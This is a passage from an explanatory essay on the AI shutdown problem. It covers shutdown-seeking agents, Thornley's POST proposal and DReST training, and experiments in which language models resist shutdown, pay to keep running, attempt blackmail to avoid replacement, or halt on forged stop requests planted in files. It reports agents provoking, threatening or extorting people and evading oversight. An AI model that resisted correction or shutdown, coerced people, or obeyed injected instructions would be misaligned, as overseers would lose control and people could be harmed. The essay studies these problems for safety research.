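A slow shutdown also gives the agent a reason to resist. Halfway through the task, the value of carrying on (V) is −50 and the value of a slow shutdown (D) is −120, so the agent is now averse to the shutdown that people use when it misbehaves. Designers could shorten the delay as the work progresses. With 50 steps left, any delay between about 44 and 50 steps deters provocation without giving the agent a reason to resist. If provoking people took 1 step instead of 5, the range would shrink to between 49 and 50. Designers would again have to match D closely to V, which a shutdown goal was supposed to make unnecessary.

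The 2023 draft suggested a different penalty, in which designers give the agent the goal of reaching a "happy" shutdown and avoiding a "sad" one, with a button for each, and threaten to press the sad button if the agent is manipulative. That button could work instantly, so people wouldn't have to wait. But the agent would have the usual reasons to disable it or to stop people from reaching it.

### Giving the agent an easier way out

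Another option is to keep the off switch fast and give the agent a harmless way to shut itself down that is easier than manipulating people. Conitzer suggests puzzles that test whether the agent can work out what people think and want. Solving them would open the inner barrier, so an agent learning to manipulate people could reach its shutdown button before it manipulates anyone.

Conitzer also suggests a public website that opens the barrier, or shuts the agent down directly, as soon as anyone visits it on the agent's behalf. An agent that can manipulate people in dangerous ways could surely persuade someone to visit a web page. If this took 3 steps and always worked, the agent's return would be −3, compared with −15 for provoking people, so it would choose the website.

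But getting a user to visit the website may also be much easier than completing the task. If an agent talks to 1,000 people a day and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of following its link, it has about a 10% chance of shutting down each day, even if it isn't especially persuasive. Operators could warn users not to follow the link, but if every user obeyed, the agent might find provocation easier again. Conitzer accepts that developers may not get all these judgments right.

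Goldstein and Robinson think the objection would be decisive only if somebody showed that no environment could work. They doubt that anyone could easily show this, though they are less sure about superintelligent agents. They also suggest using vetted shutdown-seeking AIs to help design environments for new ones. But a developer about to run a powerful agent needs evidence that its particular environment will work, and the lack of a proof that the task is impossible doesn't provide that.

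Soares and colleagues object to any design that gives an agent a reason to resist and then blocks each way it might do so. They write that if a toaster is going to burn the bread, an engineer shouldn't add a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. The objection applies only partly to shutdown-seeking agents, because if a barrier around the button fails, the agent only switches itself off. But if the measures to stop it from provoking people into shutting it down fail, people may already have been harmed by the time it stops.

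### Failing safely and trying again

Goldstein and Robinson reply more broadly that shutdown is a safe way to fail. If the agent manipulates people, it ends up switched off, and its developers learn how to improve the next version. This argument is good in the case of the AI that makes disturbing pictures, since its first failure does very little harm.

A commenter on the Meeseeks post also thought bullying was a relatively benign failure, but added that people might retry until the agent failed in some other way, or that it might fail catastrophically on the first try. Developers who keep adjusting the agent until they stop noticing provocation could also end up with one that provokes people less obviously. For example, an agent that seems to break down for innocent reasons would pass their tests.

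Using shutdown-seeking agents only in development would protect the public from manipulation, though the proposal's proponents acknowledge that it removes the tripwire after release. Developers would still be exposed, but they are better placed than most users to expect manipulation and can keep the agent away from anything important. The approach also relies on lessons from these agents applying to agents with other goals, and a laboratory might learn a lot about agents that seek shutdown without finding out how the released version will try to avoid it.

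### Extortion in which the defence is also the ransom

In the discussion of the 2023 draft, one reader argued that a shutdown-seeking AI might threaten or cause suffering on a large scale. In the reader's view, the AI would have little reason to stop at a threat if it could do more harm by staying on, because greater harm would make people more likely to switch it off. The reader acknowledged that the AI might want to leave enough people alive to switch it off.

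Another participant replied that any agent whose goal depends on what people do could make threats. The first reader then compared two AIs that threaten to destroy a building, one that wants to be shut down and one that wants money for a factory.

People can respond to the second AI's threat by switching it off, which it wants to avoid. Suppose it expects a reward of 10 from continuing to run and another 10 if people comply, but gets 0 if they refuse and switch it off. It gains from making the threat only if it expects people to comply more than half the time. The AI that wants shutdown doesn't face this risk, because switching it off both defends against the threat and meets its demand. People could refuse by leaving it on, but then it could carry out the threat.

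The reader also argued that people can trust this bargain more. If they pay the factory AI, they have to hope it keeps its word. Shutting down the other AI directly removes the source of the harm, so people are more likely to comply, and that AI has more reason to expect a threat to work. Giving in is also less risky for the victims, because an agent that is off can't make a second demand unless someone restarts it.

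The comparison also assumes that people can switch off the AI that wants money. If it can block the switch, it has little to fear from making a threat. Agents that want to stay on may use coercion too. LawAI, a legal research group, describes tests in which Anthropic gave 16 language models from several companies access to a simulated company's email. Nearly every model was willing to attempt blackmail or other serious crimes to avoid replacement or shutdown. The tests show that designers can't avoid extortion just by rejecting shutdown as a goal, but they don't show how often a shutdown-seeking model would make threats.

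### Complying at once

The participant who saw nothing special about these threats proposed that people commit to shutting the AI down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. They would lose the AI's work, but each shutdown would push developers to align the next version better.

In the worked example, a threat that takes 1 step and always succeeds has a return of −1, so the agent would never do the 100-step task. It would be useless, but it would have no reason to carry out the threat. If people took 50 steps to decide, but would act within 5 if the agent caused real harm, the agent could save 45 steps by causing it. A fast response therefore gives the agent less reason to cause harm and reduces the damage it can do.

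If people commit to shutting an agent down whenever it makes a plausible threat, the agent might have to show that it can do harm before they believe it. They could avoid this by shutting it down whenever it asks, but that would give the agent control over its own shutdown. The commitment also has to hold under commercial pressure. A company whose customers rely on an agent may want to argue with it before shutting it down, and an agent that expects an argument has a reason to make its threat more convincing.

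Whether operators should comply at once with an agent's request to be shut down or delay the shutdown depends on how much harm the agent can do before people stop it. If an agent can only send text to a few colleagues who are watching it, the worst it can do in ten minutes may be to insult them. Its operators can make it wait, and it may then go back to work. If an agent controls a power network, it could cause a blackout in seconds, so its operators need to shut it down at once.

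Operators might try to combine the policies by responding slowly to minor misbehaviour and immediately to serious threats. But this gives the agent a reason to escalate. If a serious threat takes 20 steps and always brings an immediate shutdown, its return is −20, which is much better than −100 for the task. The combination therefore works only for agents that can't make a serious threat, or that have an easier way to shut themselves down before they can make one.

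## Scaling rewards so that the agent has no preference about when it stops

An agent may provoke people into switching it off if it prefers to stop, or resist being switched off if it prefers to continue. Thornley proves that, under fairly mild conditions, any agent that cares whether someone presses its shutdown button will try to influence whether that happens, even if the agent doesn't maximise reward. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will usually care. One way to avoid this problem is to train agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs.

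### Three theorems about the shutdown button

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else. If the agent prefers what would happen without a press, it reliably tries to prevent one. If it prefers what would happen after a press, it reliably tries to cause one. The proof assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

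- It ranks any two options the same way, whatever else is on offer.
- It predicts what it would do next and takes that into account now.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself, only about the results.
- It doesn't mind moving probability between outcomes that it is indifferent between.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
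- It prefers a higher chance of whichever outcome it prefers.

A reward-maximiser that gets no bonus or penalty for touching the button meets all six conditions, so the comparison between V and D is a special case. Utility indifference violates the first condition, but Thornley cites the failures that Soares and colleagues found in that approach.

The second theorem shows that an agent rarely lacks a preference about the button. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a short run to 2 in a long one, and 3 in a long run to 3 in a short one. It can therefore be indifferent between each short outcome and at most one long outcome. That covers at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs, and in the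 remaining 30 or more the agent has a reason to influence the button.

The first theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing by tampering. Real tampering takes time and energy, which might deter an agent, but the third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes give up reward to tamper. Suppose an agent earns 4 now and will earn 5 later unless someone presses the button. It is patient enough to give up 1 now for 2 more later, so it prefers 3 now and 7 later to 4 now and 5 later. If it also prefers carrying on to shutdown, it must prefer 3 now and 7 later to 4 now followed by shutdown, which means it would give up 1 now to keep running. A more patient agent would give up more, and an agent with no patience would not be very useful.

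Designers could try to break the third condition by training agents to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts they could be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough, because "tampering" is a complicated concept and nobody can yet predict AI behaviour well. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes would break this condition anyway once somebody asked it to stop.

The second and third theorems also assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's own proposal drops this assumption.

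### Lacking a preference without being indifferent

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) illustrates incomplete preferences with ice cream. A customer chooses at random between pistachio and mint. The next day, the shop has chocolate chips to put in the mint. The customer prefers mint with chips to plain mint, but still chooses at random between mint with chips and pistachio. If the customer had been indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they would have chosen mint with chips over pistachio.

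This is a preferential gap. Comparing two numbers can't produce one, so an agent like this doesn't have a single V and a single D to compare.

Thornley counts an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it picks between them at random.

The customer's gap has limits, since adding raisins to the mint might make it bad enough that the customer would prefer pistachio. Thornley wants an agent whose gap has no limits, so that no improvement or worsening, however large, makes it prefer a short run to a long one or the reverse.

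Economists commonly object that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. A customer who prefers mint with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between either of them and pistachio, might swap mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint. A capable agent might notice this danger and complete its preferences to avoid it. Thornley answers that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing any swap that would leave it worse off than where it began. Some philosophers call this irrational because it lets the past affect what the agent chooses now. That matters little to an engineer who only needs agents to behave this way, provided training can produce the behaviour.

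### Preferences only between runs of the same length

A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until it shuts down, and its length is the time that takes. Thornley's condition, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories or POST, has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

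A fact-finding agent that satisfies POST prefers 5 facts to 4 whether both runs are short or both are long. But it chooses at random between 4 facts in a short run and 5 in a long one, and would still do so if the long run offered 500. It has no preference in any of the 36 pairs from the second theorem, but still tries to find as many facts as it can in the time it has.

An agent that satisfies POST can have almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length. Thornley argues that POST would make even an agent that only wants paperclips accept shutdown. The main exception is an agent that values resisting shutdown for its own sake. POST is meant as a backup in case designers fail to give an agent good goals, and it should be easier to train than good goals because it is much simpler.

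### From random choice to accepting shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long runs need not resist shutdown half the time, because outside training it never gets to choose a definite length. If it resists, it might have a 1% chance of stopping at the first step and a 99% chance of stopping at the second. If it doesn't resist, those chances might be reversed. Both options could lead to either length, and POST allows the agent to have preferences between such options.

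According to Thornley, a competent agent should always give every length a nonzero probability under each of its options. If it gave some length a probability of exactly zero, no evidence could change its mind, and it would accept ruinous bets against that length.

The argument then runs in four steps:

1. With three further assumptions about sensible choice, POST extends to uncertain options. The agent has no preference between two gambles that have no possible length in common.
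2. A competent agent doesn't pay to move probability between outcomes that it has no preference between. Suppose a shop gives away ice cream by spinning a wheel, and a customer has no preference between the flavours on it. The customer won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.
3. The agent therefore never pays to move probability from one length to another. Thornley calls this neutrality.
4. Resisting shutdown almost always costs something, so a neutral agent doesn't do it.

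In Thornley's example, an agent that only wants paperclips can accept shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| | Accept | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it stops after one step | 1 (90% likely) | 0 (10% likely) |
| Paperclips if it stops after two steps | 3 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from accepting. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. It accepts, because accepting brings one more paperclip at every length.

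The argument depends mostly on the second step. Thornley argues that the agent will learn it in training, because an agent that wastes its user's money influencing things the user doesn't care about will score badly. That is plausible when the user doesn't mind which cup of coffee arrives. But users usually do care how long an agent runs, so ordinary training might reward it for paying to keep running, and designers would have to prevent that.

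The fourth step has exceptions. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that was the best site, without using any extra resources to block the button. Several separate off switches would probably deal with this. An agent might also build helpers that resist shutdown, if they are good at making paperclips. Thornley expects it to copy itself, since that is the easiest way to get a capable helper, and the copies would be neutral too. But an agent with internet access could use another company's model, which might not have been trained to be neutral.

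Neutral agents can also manage the news, as agents under utility indifference do. Suppose an agent has made $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. If the coin lands badly, it will make nothing more and stop at step 4. If the coin lands well, people will probably shut it down at step 3, but if they don't, it will make another $3 and stop at step 4. The agent could build a robot now that resists shutdown after a good toss:

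| | Leave things alone | Build the robot free | Build the robot for $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average if it stops at step 3 | $2 | $2 | $1 |
| Average if it stops at step 4 | $2.50 | $3.33 | $2.33 |

The agent builds the robot if it is free, because a stop at step 4 is then more likely to follow a good toss, but not if it costs $1. Thornley relies on such robots costing enough to deter agents, and on agents not paying extra to hide them from people.

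### A reward that shrinks when the agent repeats itself

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small task many times over. Each attempt is a mini-episode, and the whole series is a meta-episode. In mini-episode number i, collecting a coin of value c earns

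λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1 (0.9 in the gridworld experiments), a is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length.

Dividing by m puts the lengths on the same scale. If the best coin in a short run is worth 2 and the best in a long run is worth 4, the agent earns 1 for collecting either, before the other factor applies. That factor compares how many times the agent has chosen this length with (i − 1)/k, the number expected if it had chosen every length equally. The agent earns less than 1 for a length it has overused and can earn more than 1 for a length it has neglected.

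With two lengths, an agent that chooses long three times and then short, always taking the best coin, earns:

| Mini-episode | Length | a | Exponent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | long | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | long | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | long | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | short | 0 | −1.5 | 1.17 |

The total is 4.02. If the agent had chosen long again in the last mini-episode, it would have earned 0.85 there and 3.70 in all.

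An agent with a memory could earn even more by following a fixed sequence. Choosing long twice and then short twice earns 4.11, but an agent that learned this sequence would never choose at random. The designers therefore make sure that the agent can't tell which mini-episode it is in or what it chose before, so it can learn only a probability of choosing each length. Over four mini-episodes, the average reward is 3.70 for an agent that always chooses long, 3.90 for one that chooses long 80% of the time, and 4.01 for one that chooses each length half the time.

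The agent still has a reason to do well in each run, because taking the coin worth 2 in a long run would halve its reward. Thornley and colleagues prove that whenever a meta-episode has more than one mini-episode, the policy with the highest expected reward is to choose every length equally often and collect as much as possible in each.

DReST can change an agent's preferences because its multiplier depends on the length the agent picks, whereas multiplying every reward by one constant can't. For the same reason, normalising advantages doesn't cancel DReST's effect, though it does cancel a uniform reward shift. DReST also doesn't require the agent to want reward. POST describes how the agent chooses, so training only has to reinforce the habit of choosing between lengths at random.

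In a complicated task, designers may not know m. Thornley and colleagues therefore trained agents without dividing by it, in a gridworld where one length led to a coin worth 1 and the other to a coin whose value they varied from 0.01 to 100. When that value was between 0.1 and 10, the agents kept choosing both lengths, and they chose the less common one at least about 11% of the time. DReST tolerates such differences because the length with the more valuable coin loses value each time the agent picks it. With λ at 0.9, choosing that length about 22 more times than the other cancels a tenfold difference in the coins. Under utility indifference, by contrast, any error in the payment gives the agent a preference.

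### How well simple agents learned it

Thornley and colleagues use two measures. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of randomness:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l, and the sum covers every length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

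Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average coins collected at length l ÷ most coins possible at length l)

With a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 4 in a long run, the two measures work like this:

| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs long and takes the 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Mixes lengths equally, takes the best coin each time | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mixes lengths equally, always takes the 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

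In the first study, the agents moved around a small grid containing walls, three coins and a button that delayed shutdown. A run lasted 4 steps, or 8 if the agent pressed the button. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten default agents, which earned the value of each coin they collected. All twenty agents used REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, with a table of probabilities instead of a neural network, and played 131,072 mini-episodes.

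Default agents almost always pressed the button and took the most valuable coin. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and took the most valuable coin they could reach whether or not they pressed it. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents, because each mini-episode trained both behaviours. But Thornley and colleagues tested each agent in the same gridworld it had trained in, so the agent could have memorised the layout.

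Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. None of the test layouts was a rotated or mirrored copy of a training layout. They used two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained each agent for 100 million steps. The table shows these results below those of the first study:

| Agents | Usefulness, default | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, default | Neutrality, DReST |
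|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, same gridworld | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| PPO, new gridworlds | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new gridworlds | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

An agent would score 0.75 on neutrality if it chose one length 79% of the time and the other 21%. So the neural networks were far from an even split, although the default agents hardly varied their choice.

Cullen and colleagues had not expected DReST agents to be more useful than default agents. They report gains of 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C (the averages they publish give 17% for A2C). The default agents did better on the training gridworlds, so the DReST agents' advantage was in handling new layouts. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing run lengths at random stopped the DReST agents from memorising routes. Usefulness only compares an agent with the best possible run of the length it chose,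 so these gains don't show that DReST agents collected more coins overall.

### Language models that can pay to keep running

Cullen and colleagues also described gridworlds in words to a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and had it choose among five courses of action. After ordinary training, the model pressed the delay button and took the more valuable coin in all 1,000 test prompts. After DReST training, it did so in 436 and took the less valuable coin without pressing the button in the other 564.

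In another 100 prompts, the model could influence a human overseer to make itself likely to run longer, which raised its expected reward but reduced human oversight. The ordinary model did so 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. The 47% is hard to interpret, because a model that had merely learned to pick options at random would also do so about half the time.

In a better test, reported in a revised version of the study, the researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered four options: a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. On kinds of task that weren't in the training prompts, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost never chose a bad run.

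The researchers then gave the models 500 prompts of a kind they had not trained on, in which they could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every possible run length. Doing so always raised the expected score, but a neutral agent would never do it.

| Model | Mean probability of paying, before | After | Prompts where paying was its likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
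| Qwen | 0.62 | 0.30 | 59% | 0.6% |
| Llama | 0.42 | 0.23 | 53% | 0% |

Qwen's probability fell from above 0.5 to below it, and Llama's, already below 0.5, fell further. A general increase in randomness would have moved both towards 0.5. This is the best evidence so far for the second step of Thornley's argument, because training the models only on choices between definite lengths also made them less willing to give something up to change uncertain ones.

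The controls support that interpretation better for Qwen than for Llama. Qwen still tended to influence shutdown when doing so improved its score at every length, and did so about half the time when it did not lower its score. After training, Llama tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. It seems to have learned a cruder rule, to leave shutdown alone, which is safer but may make it less useful.

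The remaining probabilities are high for a safety measure. If a model picks each option as often as its probabilities indicate, an average of 0.30 means that it pays to delay shutdown about three times in ten. Given ten separate chances, it would pay to delay shutdown at least once 97% of the time. At Llama's 0.23, the figure is 93%. If the model always took its likeliest option, it would almost never pay, so its behavior depends heavily on how developers turn probabilities into actions. These prompts also listed the options and their costs, whereas an agent has to find its own options. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that do longer tasks on computers.

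### What an agent gives up by ignoring how long it runs

Thorstad objects that a longer run is often worth having, because the agent can do more good with the extra time. In his example, a gridworld with two coins, a run lasts 2 steps unless the agent presses a button that adds 3 more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the neutral agent can reach one coin in a short run, it averages 1.5 coins instead of 2, yet both agents have a usefulness of 1.

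The loss has no upper limit. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still press the button half the time and would average about 50. The agent can lose a larger share of the coins when there are more possible run lengths. With ten lengths and nearly all the coins in the longest run, an agent that chose each length equally often would collect about a tenth of them.

Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not a tax dodger goes to jail, he will be richer for not having paid, so it seems better not to pay. The argument leaves out the fact that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent does the best it can for each length its run might have, and ignores its effect on that length.

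Cullen and colleagues accept part of this. They say that the average number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. But they deliberately gave up those extra coins, because an agent could score well on that measure only by reliably choosing longer runs, and such agents are liable to resist shutdown.

Thornley (2025) also replies that the agent would choose lengths at random only during training. A deployed agent always faces uncertain lengths, so it compares its options length by length. Neutrality alone doesn't determine its choice when one option is better for a short run and the other for a long one. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, in which the agent adds up an option's value across all possible lengths, ignoring how likely each one is.

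For example, an agent could earn its user $1 now, or earn nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option earns $1 whether the agent stops early or late, so its total across the two cases is $2. The second earns $0 if the agent stops early and $3 if it doesn't, for a total of $3, so the agent chooses the second. Designers can also train the agent to give some lengths more weight than others, so it needn't treat early and late shutdowns as equally likely. It then behaves like a person who is certain that nothing can change the date of their death but still saves for retirement.

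The agent also still protects itself from accidents. The length of its run depends on when it receives the shutdown signal, and a robot wrecked by a car may not receive one until much later. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot will get the signal at step 5 whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an even chance of collecting 4 units of rubbish or none, for an average of 2. If it waits a step for the traffic to clear, it collects 3, so it waits.

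This reply limits the loss in Thorstad's example, since people who want the agent to run for 5 steps can let it. It doesn't help when the agent's conduct affects whether people shut it down. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working, with a 1% chance of then being shut down, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down. If it keeps running, it earns another $100 either way. Working brings in about $100 on average and stealing about $3. But for each length of run, stealing brings in $1 more, so a neutral agent steals. This is the tax dodger's mistake, and it costs the user about $97 and breaks the law.

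Thornley responds that the agent won't resist being shut down, so people can retrain it to care about theft. If stolen money is worth nothing to it, working is better at both lengths. Retraining suits faults that people can notice and survive. It helps less when an agent's first reckless act does irreversible harm, because a neutral agent won't hold back to avoid being shut down. It is also unknown how much ordinary work a neutral agent would give up, and Cullen and colleagues leave measuring this to future experiments.

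## How current language models respond when told to stop

Whether the safety tax of designs such as POST is justified depends partly on how language models already behave when told to stop.

In an experiment that Thorstad examines in detail, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models received a notice that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

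An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and 2% when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, then clarified the instructions further by telling three models to comply by continuing to run the command. Resistance fell to zero and stayed there when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

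This is evidence against those models having a strong wish to survive, because the prospect of replacement made no difference. It is weaker evidence against Russell's coffee argument, because the clearer instruction made obedience part of the task. Developers can't be sure they have written such an instruction for every situation.

### Letting the agent check who is asking

A model may also doubt that a request to stop is genuine. Attackers hide commands in files and web pages that agents read, and a secure agent should ignore those commands. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate this doubt from unwillingness to stop.

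Researchers took recordings of agents at work on software tasks, cut each one off partway, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to respond. The model's instructions identified the trusted operator by a cryptographic key. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask to have the request's signature checked. The six requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a notice that a production system had failed. With seven models, 150 tasks or sessions and ten positions for each request, this made 63,000 tests.

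Biyani and colleagues counted postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as non-compliance. The non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions). Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

These figures leave out empty or garbled replies that neither stopped nor continued the work. With those replies included, models stopped in 96.8%, 90.3% and 96.7% of cases on the three sets.

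Some models carried on after the check had confirmed the request, which accounted for 61% of the non-compliance on SWE-chat. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed shutdown because it had not yet submitted a fix it had finished.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the six requests without a key or a signature check. Non-compliance rose for every model on at least one of the two benchmarks, and Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench reached 47.5%. Silent replies count as non-compliance in those runs but not in the main runs, which exaggerates the rise. The table therefore counts every failure to stop on Terminal-Bench. Its last column covers a separate test of forged requests.

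| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without | Stopped for a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

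DeepSeek is the exception, since it stopped more often without the check. On SWE-bench, the other models' rates also rose, except Grok's, which stayed at zero.

### Stopping for the wrong person

Biyani and colleagues forged stop requests by planting a message in data that the agent read during its task, such as a spreadsheet or a code file. The message said that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. The agent should ignore such a message, because otherwise anyone who can add a line to a file could halt its work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the most obedient models when the request was genuine, stopped in 26 of 32 cases.

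Raising the reward for shutdown can make an agent more likely to stop for forged requests. Suppose stopping for a genuine request is worth 10 more to the agent than carrying on, and stopping for a forged one is worth 10 less. The agent stops if it thinks the request is more likely genuine than forged. If designers add 8 to the reward for every shutdown, those values become +18 and −2, and the agent stops if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the request is genuine. If they add more than 10, it stops for any request.

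A related experiment shows that telling agents to be cautious can make them much more vulnerable to false warnings. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false warnings, such as an urgent compliance hold, in documents that agents read while doing legitimate work. With ordinary instructions, the warnings made Gemini 3 Flash fail 9.8% of 51 tasks that it otherwise completed. With an instruction to put caution first, it failed 86.3%, although it did just as well as before on tasks without a false warning. The same instruction raised the failure rate from 21.6% to 64.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 27.5% to 41.2% for GPT-5.4. The agents were responding to warnings about a task, not shutdown requests, but an attacker could exploit a general readiness to stop in either case.

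Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check a message's source can reduce one failure only by increasing the other. Their detailed results suggest this tradeoff isn't fixed. When an unsigned emergency message arrived as a genuine request, Kimi and DeepSeek stopped every time and Fable 5 stopped 96% of the time. All three usually ignored the same message when it was inside a file. The models seem to have judged the message partly by where it appeared.

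A signature check helps only if the agent uses it. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped for 99.7% of the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench but verified only 6.9% of them, so it would probably have obeyed many forgeries too. Biyani and colleagues didn't include forged requests in the runs with a check. To counter false warnings, Xiao labeled the source of each piece of information and told agents to check warnings against official records. Compared with the cautious instruction, this raised completion despite a false warning on 15 document tasks from 13% to 100% for Gemini and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. A shutdown reward would need a similar condition, so that training rewards the agent for stopping only if the right person asked.

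### Preference, confusion or habit

Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons that agents gave for not stopping:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop, but selects "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
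| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

The fourth row looks like confusion about which action to choose. Another kind of confusion appeared when the agent was told it had used 95% of its token budget and must terminate. Kimi replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the runs without a signature check, this request failed 31% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 3% for the overseer's emergency halt. Both requests were orders to terminate immediately, so a preference about being off doesn't easily explain the difference.

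Agents that gave no reason may have continued out of the kind of habit Turner describes, without weighing whether to stop. In the runs without a check, 77% of non-compliant responses continued without choosing to postpone or refuse.

The timing of resistance is also mixed. If an agent values a reward that comes at the end of its task, the continuation value rises as the end approaches, because the reward is discounted over a shorter delay. DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench fits this pattern. It rose from 1.6% in the first tenth of the recordings to 6.1% in the last. But Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called fewer requests suspicious.

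A model's explanation may also have little to do with what caused its behaviour. A better test is to change what happens to the agent and keep everything else the same. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this in part of a study of 15 models. A simulated person asked an agent with working tools to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or give up access to a system. In 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed.

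Four comparisons varied who would bear the cost of the decision:

| Decision | Condition | Resisted | Other condition | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a knowledge test honestly | A high score leads to the agent's deletion | 24% | The score changes nothing | 5% |
| Label transcripts to train a lie detector | It will monitor the agent | 21% | It will monitor another agent or a person | 7% |
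| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds a clinic's only notes | 54% | It holds no such notes | 10% |
| Apply a cost cut | It removes the agent | 51% | It removes an ordinary tool | 64% |

The first two comparisons are the clearest evidence that some models treat their own fate as a reason. In the other two, agents protected patients' notes and ordinary software at least as readily as themselves. When agents faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, they cited their own fate in 3% of episodes, down from 10%, but still cited the task in 12%.

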